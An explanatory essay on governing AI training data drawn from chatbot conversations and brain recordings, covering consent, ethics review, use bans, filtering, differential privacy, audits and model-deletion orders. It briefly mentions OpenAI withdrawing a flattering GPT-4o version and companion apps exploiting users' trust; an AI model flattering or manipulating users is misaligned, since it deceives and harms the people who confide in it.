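Reusing medical recordings is an even greater problem for consent, because many of the people recorded never expected to contribute to anything like AI development. A brain foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from brain recordings much as a language model learns from text. Developers hide a short stretch of a recording, and the model predicts the missing part from what comes before and after. After many rounds of this, the model has learned the usual patterns in brain signals, and developers can adapt it to a particular task with few examples. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, BrainWave, that needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease.

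BrainWave was trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings, whereas a traditional epilepsy detector might use about 80. Brain activity has no equivalent of the public web, so developers combine data from headsets and implants with archives that hospitals and universities have opened to other scientists after removing identifiers. An archive from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia holds seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients, and several leading models have trained on it. Emotiv, the company that lost to Girardi in court in Chile, has trained a model on the Temple recordings and its own data.

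Hanley and colleagues argue that technical limits used to protect patients whose consent was vague. A developer needed labelled examples for each task, so recordings labelled "seizure" went into seizure detectors, roughly as a patient might have guessed. But a foundation model needs no labels and has no fixed purpose. The researchers describe how a patient could agree to future research, a university could train a diagnostic model on the recordings and publish it, and a surveillance firm could adapt it to monitor employees' stress. Each step is technically easy, and neither the patient nor the university could reasonably have expected the last one.

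Broad consent wording has failed before. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, and most believed it was for diabetes research. The consent form covered medical and behavioural disorders more generally, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010 for $700,000.

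For new recordings, Hanley and colleagues want consent forms to mention general-purpose training and the possibility of commercial, non-medical uses. For old archives, they say developers should check the terms and leave out recordings whose terms did not anticipate such training, unless they get further authorisation or have "a robust justification". When developers mix sources, the strictest terms should apply to the whole model for now. The exception for a robust justification may be too generous, since almost any developer can point to a disease the model might help diagnose. The rule on mixed sources is tougher, because one archive restricted to non-commercial research could stop a company from selling the model. That would give developers a good reason to sort their data before training.

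The paper also raises the problem of unrepresentative archives. Hospital data over-represent wealthy, insured and often white patients. Some EEG caps fit certain hairstyles badly, so people with those hairstyles produce noisier signals or are excluded. In one study, a conventional program for detecting Parkinson's disease from EEG was right for 81% of men and 64% of women. A foundation model could carry such a weakness into every product built on it. Almost nobody has systematically tested these models for bias, so it is not known whether larger and more varied data narrow or widen such gaps.

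Public money and patients' goodwill built many of these archives, and companies can now use them in proprietary products. American law gives patients little claim to a share of the profits. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court ruled that a patient had no property rights in the cells his doctors had used to develop a lucrative product. Hanley and colleagues think contributors should have some claim, but they are wary of paying individuals because payment could pressure poor people to sell what they would otherwise keep private. They prefer to give benefits to the institutions and communities that supplied the data, such as cheaper access to the resulting tools.

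They argue that brain data deserve stronger protection than text, partly because the data come from the body and partly because doctors and researchers have always governed them strictly. The second reason is better because it rests on what patients were led to expect. It applies just as well to a therapist's notes, and to some extent to messages sent to a crisis line.

### Would review stall product improvement?

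Companies change their products constantly, and a board that meets once a month could not approve every change. Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that attracted the most clicks (KevinMD, 2014), and experiments like these don't need an ethics committee.

Existing rules leave room for such work. The Belmont commission distinguished research from practice, which aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client. American hospitals also treat quality improvement as separate from research. A ward that records its own infection rates to see whether a new cleaning routine is working there does not normally need IRB review, but it does if it designs the project to find out whether the routine works in hospitals generally.

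Much of what AI companies do with chats resembles the work on the ward. A team that finds out why its chatbot gives wrong doses and fixes the problem is improving its own service. OpenAI could have withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o just as quickly under these rules, since stopping something harmful needs no approval. Other work is plainly research, including published studies of users' emotions. Review does not have to prevent such research. An IRB approved the trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days.

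Training is harder to classify. It is not practice in the commission's sense, because it does not aim at the well-being of the person who wrote the chat. It may not be research either, if the company publishes nothing. But training a general model that a company rents to thousands of businesses goes far beyond improving the service in which people confided. Crisis Text Line used its conversations to identify the texters at highest risk and answer them first, which was ordinary quality improvement, but it also used them to help Loris sell customer-service software, which was not.

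Publication is a poor test of which projects need review. KevinMD pointed out that Facebook would have avoided the controversy if it had manipulated users' feelings purely for internal purposes, and said that the rules create "weird disincentives". A better test would consider the risk and how far the project departs from the original service. Under that test, a board would review experiments on people's moods, the release of transcripts, and the use of confessions in an unrelated product, but not routine fixes.

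A board would not have to examine every training run either. The Common Rule lets a single experienced reviewer approve some low-risk studies, and the Declaration of Taipei calls for a committee to approve a whole database and then monitor its use. A company could similarly submit its plan for collecting conversations about suicide, state the purposes of the collection, and return to the board when it wanted to add a purpose. This would take time and money, but far less than the objection assumes.

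A more serious problem is that a company's board might never refuse a project. The Common Rule bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but requires only one member from outside the institution. A company could fill the other seats with its own employees, whose jobs may depend on the product. Zurich's committee had less reason to please the researchers and saw the problem, but had no power to stop them.

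## Which safeguards could work where consent does not?

An ethics board can reject a project, but it has no authority over an insurer that buys the finished model years later. Other safeguards impose duties on whoever holds the data or uses the model, regardless of what people consented to. The safeguards take effect at different stages, and most fail in predictable ways.

### Banning uses

A law could forbid employers and insurers from basing decisions on inferences about someone's mental state. José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi in the Chilean case, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that rules on use protect people without freezing basic research. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends rules against harmful inferences "regardless of the data source". Such rules would cover chats and answer Solove's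 complaint that neural-data laws miss what companies learn from ordinary data.

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information in their decisions. It does not cover life insurers, which can often still ask for that information. A similar law could cover data on mental states, whether disclosed, inferred or measured, and employment and insurance regulators could enforce it.

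Such a law would be hard to enforce because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and the employer can say she lacked experience. *Mind Your Mind*, a consumer guide to brain data (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026), recommends that companies disclose what they infer about people and let them challenge automated decisions. Without a duty to disclose, few people would know they had a case.

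Courts need their own rule on the use of data about mental states. The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report recommends prohibiting coercive lie detection from brain signals and the purported decoding of thoughts, intentions or memories, according to Inside BCI. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) also cites the report's warning that recordings from a gaming headset could end up as evidence. The proposed ban covers only neurotechnology, so a prosecutor could still use a chat log.

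The EU AI Act already bans AI systems from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans them from exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whatever data a system uses. The second does not list loneliness, so a regulator acting against a companion app that exploits it would probably have to prove both manipulation and significant harm.

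None of these bans stops training. In the example from Hanley and colleagues, a ban on use would stop the surveillance firm from using the model, but the model would already have been trained on the patients' recordings.

### Opt-in training and the filtering paradox

A stricter rule would forbid training on anyone's conversations unless that person had turned training on. Lyreskog and colleagues advise headset buyers to be wary of policies that mention "algorithm training" without a separate opt-in. A regulator could check whether a chatbot has a separate opt-in by opening an account and looking at the settings. The rule could cover all three routes if it included labels and recordings, but it would give the woman's husband no say.

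If lawmakers required an opt-in for intimate conversations but not for questions about spreadsheets, companies would still have to examine and label chats to know which ones to leave out. The EU's proposed duty to delete sensitive data has the same flaw.

The European AI Forum, which speaks for AI companies, calls this flaw in the EU duty a "structural paradox" in its statement *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026). Companies may also have to search for sensitive data again each time they check that their safeguards work. According to ztfr.eu, the Council's mid-2026 text required them to do these checks regularly and document the results throughout a system's life. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), also wants the duty to last that long.

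Filters also make mistakes. Anthropic found people seeking emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of chats. Suppose the same share of a million chats is intimate. A filter that caught 90% of the intimate chats and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would leave 2,900 intimate chats in the training set and discard about 19,400 ordinary ones. These error rates are invented, but with any filter, a stricter setting misses fewer intimate chats and discards more ordinary ones.

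The European AI Forum proposes replacing mandatory filtering with safeguards such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model reveal sensitive text. This would end the paradox because the confessions would stay in the training data. The testing would show whether outsiders could extract them, but it would not help someone who objects to the company learning from them at all.

The Commission's proposal makes a similar concession for finished models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the proposal would let a company block memorised data instead of removing it if removal would mean re-engineering the model.

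Companies could make filtering less intrusive by running the filter on the user's phone, so that they never receive its labels. Legislators could also exclude everything people type into companion and therapy apps. This avoids classifying individual chats, but it doesn't protect people who confide in a general assistant. Requiring an opt-in for all chats would mean companies had nothing to sort until someone agreed, but it would also leave them with the least data.

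### A duty like a therapist's

A therapist may not repeat what a patient says or exploit it for gain, even if the patient never read a privacy policy. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty modelled on those of doctors and lawyers. These duties arise from the relationship between the company and the person, so they would cover chats, labels and brain recordings equally.

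Under such a duty, a chatbot company could not sell the woman's confession or use her trust in the chatbot to keep her subscribed. It is less clear whether the company could train on the confession. The company would argue that training improves the service she uses, which might well be consistent with loyalty. A confidentiality rule would settle this only if it expressly mentioned training.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposed duty of loyalty to users in a 2019 article, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from exactly what users would refuse. The law could rank users first, but legislators would then have to list what loyalty forbids, and the duty would begin to resemble a set of bans on particular uses of data.

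Confidentiality would be harder to enforce against chatbot companies than against therapists. A licensing board can revoke a therapist's licence, but chatbot companies have no such licence, so users would need a regulator or a right to sue. Therapists' confidentiality also has exceptions. Since the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976, therapists in many American states have had a duty or permission to act when a patient seriously threatens someone. If lawmakers copied this exception, companies might have to monitor chats for threats.

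Even so, the duty could help in court. A law that forbade training and disclosure would remove one of Judge Rakoff's reasons for denying confidentiality, but his point that Claude is not a lawyer would still apply.

### Keeping the data out of reach

A headset can calculate a focus score itself without sending the company any data. This works well for measured data because simple programs can do the calculation and outside researchers can check what a device transmits. Lyreskog and colleagues advise people to look for "local processing" and to be suspicious of uploads by default.

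Keeping data on the user's phone works less well for chatbots, since the strongest models are too large to run there. With a smaller model, the woman's message could stay on her phone, but she might get worse advice about stopping antidepressants.

In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's text and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the company combines. Google has used this method for its phone keyboard. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed that someone who obtains one device's changes can sometimes reconstruct the text behind them, so companies need further protection, such as combining the changes before anyone can see them. The owner's text still shapes the model, so keeping it on the phone does not replace asking for consent.

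Short retention periods are easier to apply. A chat that no longer exists cannot leak or pass to a buyer in a bankruptcy. Lyreskog and colleagues propose deleting a child's brain data as soon as the data have served their purpose, so that no "neural CV" follows the child to university. Regulators can inspect deletion records. But a company can train on a chat before deleting it, and a court can suspend deletion, as one did with OpenAI.

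Aggregate analysis lets a company study chats without its staff reading them. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool that summarises and groups chats and uses a model to describe each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the system leaves out private details and drops groups that are too small. Staff see patterns they did not know to look for, which Anthropic counts as an advantage for safety work.

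Clio protects people's conversations from human readers, but a model still processes them. Dropping small groups also hides rare problems, including some a safety team would want to find. And a company could use harmless-looking totals to learn which emotional appeals keep people talking, so aggregate analysis works best alongside a ban on manipulation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

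P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, which weakens as ε rises. At ε = 0, the result reveals nothing about whether her data were included.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 users have stopped taking antidepressants. Each user's phone flips a virtual coin and reports the truth if it lands heads. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has stopped therefore sends "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't sends it 25% of the time. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one person as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

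If nobody had stopped, about 2,500 phones would report "yes". Each person who has stopped adds half a "yes" on average, so if 3,000 phones report "yes", the company can estimate that 1,000 people have stopped, with a typical error of about 90. But a single answer reveals little. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular woman had stopped should raise that estimate only to 25% after seeing her "yes".

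The method is too inaccurate for rare states. If 1,500 of a million users were planning suicide, the estimate would typically be off by nearly 900. With the same ε, the company could reduce the error to about one person by collecting everyone's true answer, counting the answers and adding a little noise to the total, but it would then know everyone's answer.

Differential privacy can also be applied during training. At each step, the program limits how much any one text can change the weights, then adds random noise. In 2025 Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, with an ε (the limit on privacy loss) of at most 2. Google judged it about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The guarantee applied to passages of 1,024 tokens, not to people, so someone who told the same story in many passages would have weaker protection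 than someone who told it once. A regulator who required companies to publish ε would also have to specify whether it should apply to passages or to people.

The noise that differential privacy adds during training does the most damage to what a model learns from few examples. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. The method is designed to let a model learn patterns that many people share without depending on any one person's data. Slingshot AI could therefore have trained its depression model this way and still used it to score people outside the training set. Differential privacy applies equally to text and brain signals, but it protects only the people in the training set, and only against exposure of their data.

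### Audits and orders to delete models

Companies write their own impact assessments, including the mental data version that Ienca and Malgieri propose, so an outsider needs to check whether they keep their promises. An auditor could open accounts with training turned off, type unusual invented confessions, and later test whether a new model assigns those sentences unusually high probability. Noor and colleagues' statistical test worked well on small models. But in 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues found that such tests were barely better than chance on text from the pre-training of large models, so an auditor would also need access to the company's training records.

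Voluntary schemes for neurotechnology have begun to appear. The International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* announces a mark for responsible firms, with a closed pilot among selected organisations before launch. The World Economic Forum mentions a NeuroTrust Index, which it is developing with Duke University. Both schemes could reward careful companies, but careless ones can decline to take part. A reliable audit needs legal powers to inspect and an auditor whom the company cannot dismiss.

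If an audit finds a violation, a fine may cost less than the model is worth, so American regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy the model, as the FTC did with Everalbum. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo settled government allegations that their app for children as young as eight had collected data, including weight and food intake, without proper parental consent. The order required them to delete data collected unlawfully from children under thirteen, destroy any models or algorithms built with it, and pay $1.5 million.

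This remedy works where unlearning does not, because nobody has to separate one child's influence from another's. It can apply to any route, and the threat of it gives companies a reason to record where their data came from. But the company must first have broken the law, and in the United States, a company that disclosed its default training in its terms may not have. If only one source was unlawful, a regulator may also hesitate to destroy a general model that hundreds of millions of people use. Nor can the regulator recall copies that others have downloaded.

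Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule probably also applies to brain recordings. The rule requires certain companies outside HIPAA to tell people when someone has obtained their health information without authorisation. It helps people learn of a violation but leaves any model trained on their data in place.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

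A data trust is an organisation whose trustees manage people's data rights for their benefit. In a data cooperative, the members set the rules. MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative, lets people decide which research projects may use their data. A similar body for chatbot users could offer conversations about grief to a developer on condition that the model is never used to score individuals or sell them anything.

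A data cooperative could read contracts, hire auditors and refuse on behalf of thousands of people, none of which a lone user can do. It could accept chats, labels or brain recordings and enforce its contracts in court. The EU's Data Governance Act already recognises such cooperatives.

A trust's bargaining power depends on the law. If a company may train on its own users' chats by default, it has little reason to negotiate with a trust. Members would also have to get their data out of the company first, and people in despair are unlikely to join a cooperative before doing anything else. The husband would not be a member either. Trusts therefore make more sense as a supplement to an opt-in rule than as an alternative to it.

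### Two official proposals

In October 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a paper on governing brain data. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes the paper's study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sort their data into physiological, non-physiological, inferred and ancillary data (such as device metadata). Inferred data can include a model's conclusions about someone's emotions.

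In a webinar that LaCasse reported on, the OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki said uniform rules are unlikely to work because firms use the data so differently. The paper's five recommendations include clarifying who counts as controller and processor, settling how the law classifies brain data, and setting common standards for secure sharing. These steps would make it clearer who is responsible as data move between companies. But secure sharing could also help companies assemble larger training sets, so it protects people only if someone limits what the data can be used for.

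The firms in the paper reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities, which would have to enforce many of the safeguards described here. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, pointed out this gap, which may be the paper's most useful finding. Britain's data protection authority plans to consult on guidance for brain data in early 2027.

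In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an approach. The group is concerned with infrastructure, meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that collect and use brain data. Such a system can repeatedly infer a person's mental state, adapt to it, influence the person and measure the result.

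ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the expert group's recommendations, which include stronger protection for brain data and inferences drawn from them, rights for people affected by consequential decisions, public-interest capacity to govern the infrastructure, and a targeted review of EU law. The recommendations do not bind the Commission.

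The infrastructure approach addresses problems that consent cannot, such as who controls a pooled archive or what happens when one company adapts another's model. But the recommended protections begin with brain data. They would help an applicant rejected because of a score from her headset, but might not help one rejected because of a score from her emails. The group compares these systems with language models that draw on and shape people's thoughts and emotions, which is a good reason to give both applicants the same protection.

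### What stricter rules would cost

A ban on inferring mental states would stop companies from detecting users in crisis, which New York already requires companion apps to try to do. Legislators could instead permit detection and let companies use what they infer only to help that user. An opt-in rule for training need not interfere with this, because detection happens during the conversation and training happens later.

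Building a good detector requires examples of how desperate people write, and examples written by clinicians may be too clear and tidy. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so even if only 1% consented, there would be examples from 12,000 people. The sample is more likely to be skewed than too small, because people who fear a violent partner or an employer may be the least willing to agree.

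Developers can correct for some of the bias in who volunteers. If women make up half of users but a quarter of volunteers, a developer can count each woman's examples twice and each man's two-thirds as much. But weighting cannot recover what nobody in the sample said, and a developer cannot weight for fear of a partner without data on it. Training on everyone's data by default would represent these people better, but it would override the reluctance that keeps them out of the sample. A separate, supervised collection for safety work, with trained reviewers and no other permitted use, would be a better compromise. It would still miss some people, and developers should test for that with clinicians and former patients.

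The table applies the main designs to the invented message, assuming that each works as intended.

| Safeguard | "I stopped taking my antidepressants" | "I don't love my husband" | "I voted out of spite" | "You feel safer to talk to than he does" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use in hiring and insurance | No insurer may charge her more for it | No employer may use it, but a divorce court still could | No employer may use it | The company may still use it to keep her talking |
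| Ban on manipulation | Forbids exploiting her illness | Forbids exploiting the unhappy marriage | Forbids exploiting her anger | Forbids exploiting her trust |
| Opt-in for all training | Stays out unless she agrees | Stays out unless she agrees; her husband has no say | Stays out unless she agrees | Stays out unless she agrees; her husband has no say |
| Filter for the GDPR's special categories | Removed | Remains | Remains unless the chat reveals her politics | Remains |
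| Duty of confidentiality and loyalty | Stays private, perhaps with an exception for danger | Stays private | Stays private | Stays private, and the company may not exploit it |
| Model that runs and stays on her device | Never reaches the company | Never reaches the company | Never reaches the company | Never reaches the company |
| Deletion after thirty days | Gone, unless training came first | Gone, unless training came first | Gone, unless training came first | Gone, unless training came first |
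| Differentially private training | Hard to trace to her, but the model can learn signs of illness | Hard to trace to her, but the model can learn signs of an unhappy marriage | Hard to trace to her; the motive may be too rare to learn | Hard to trace to her, but the model can learn what wins trust |
| Order to delete the model | Ends its influence if the company broke the law | Ends its influence if the company broke the law | Ends its influence if the company broke the law | Ends its influence if the company broke the law |
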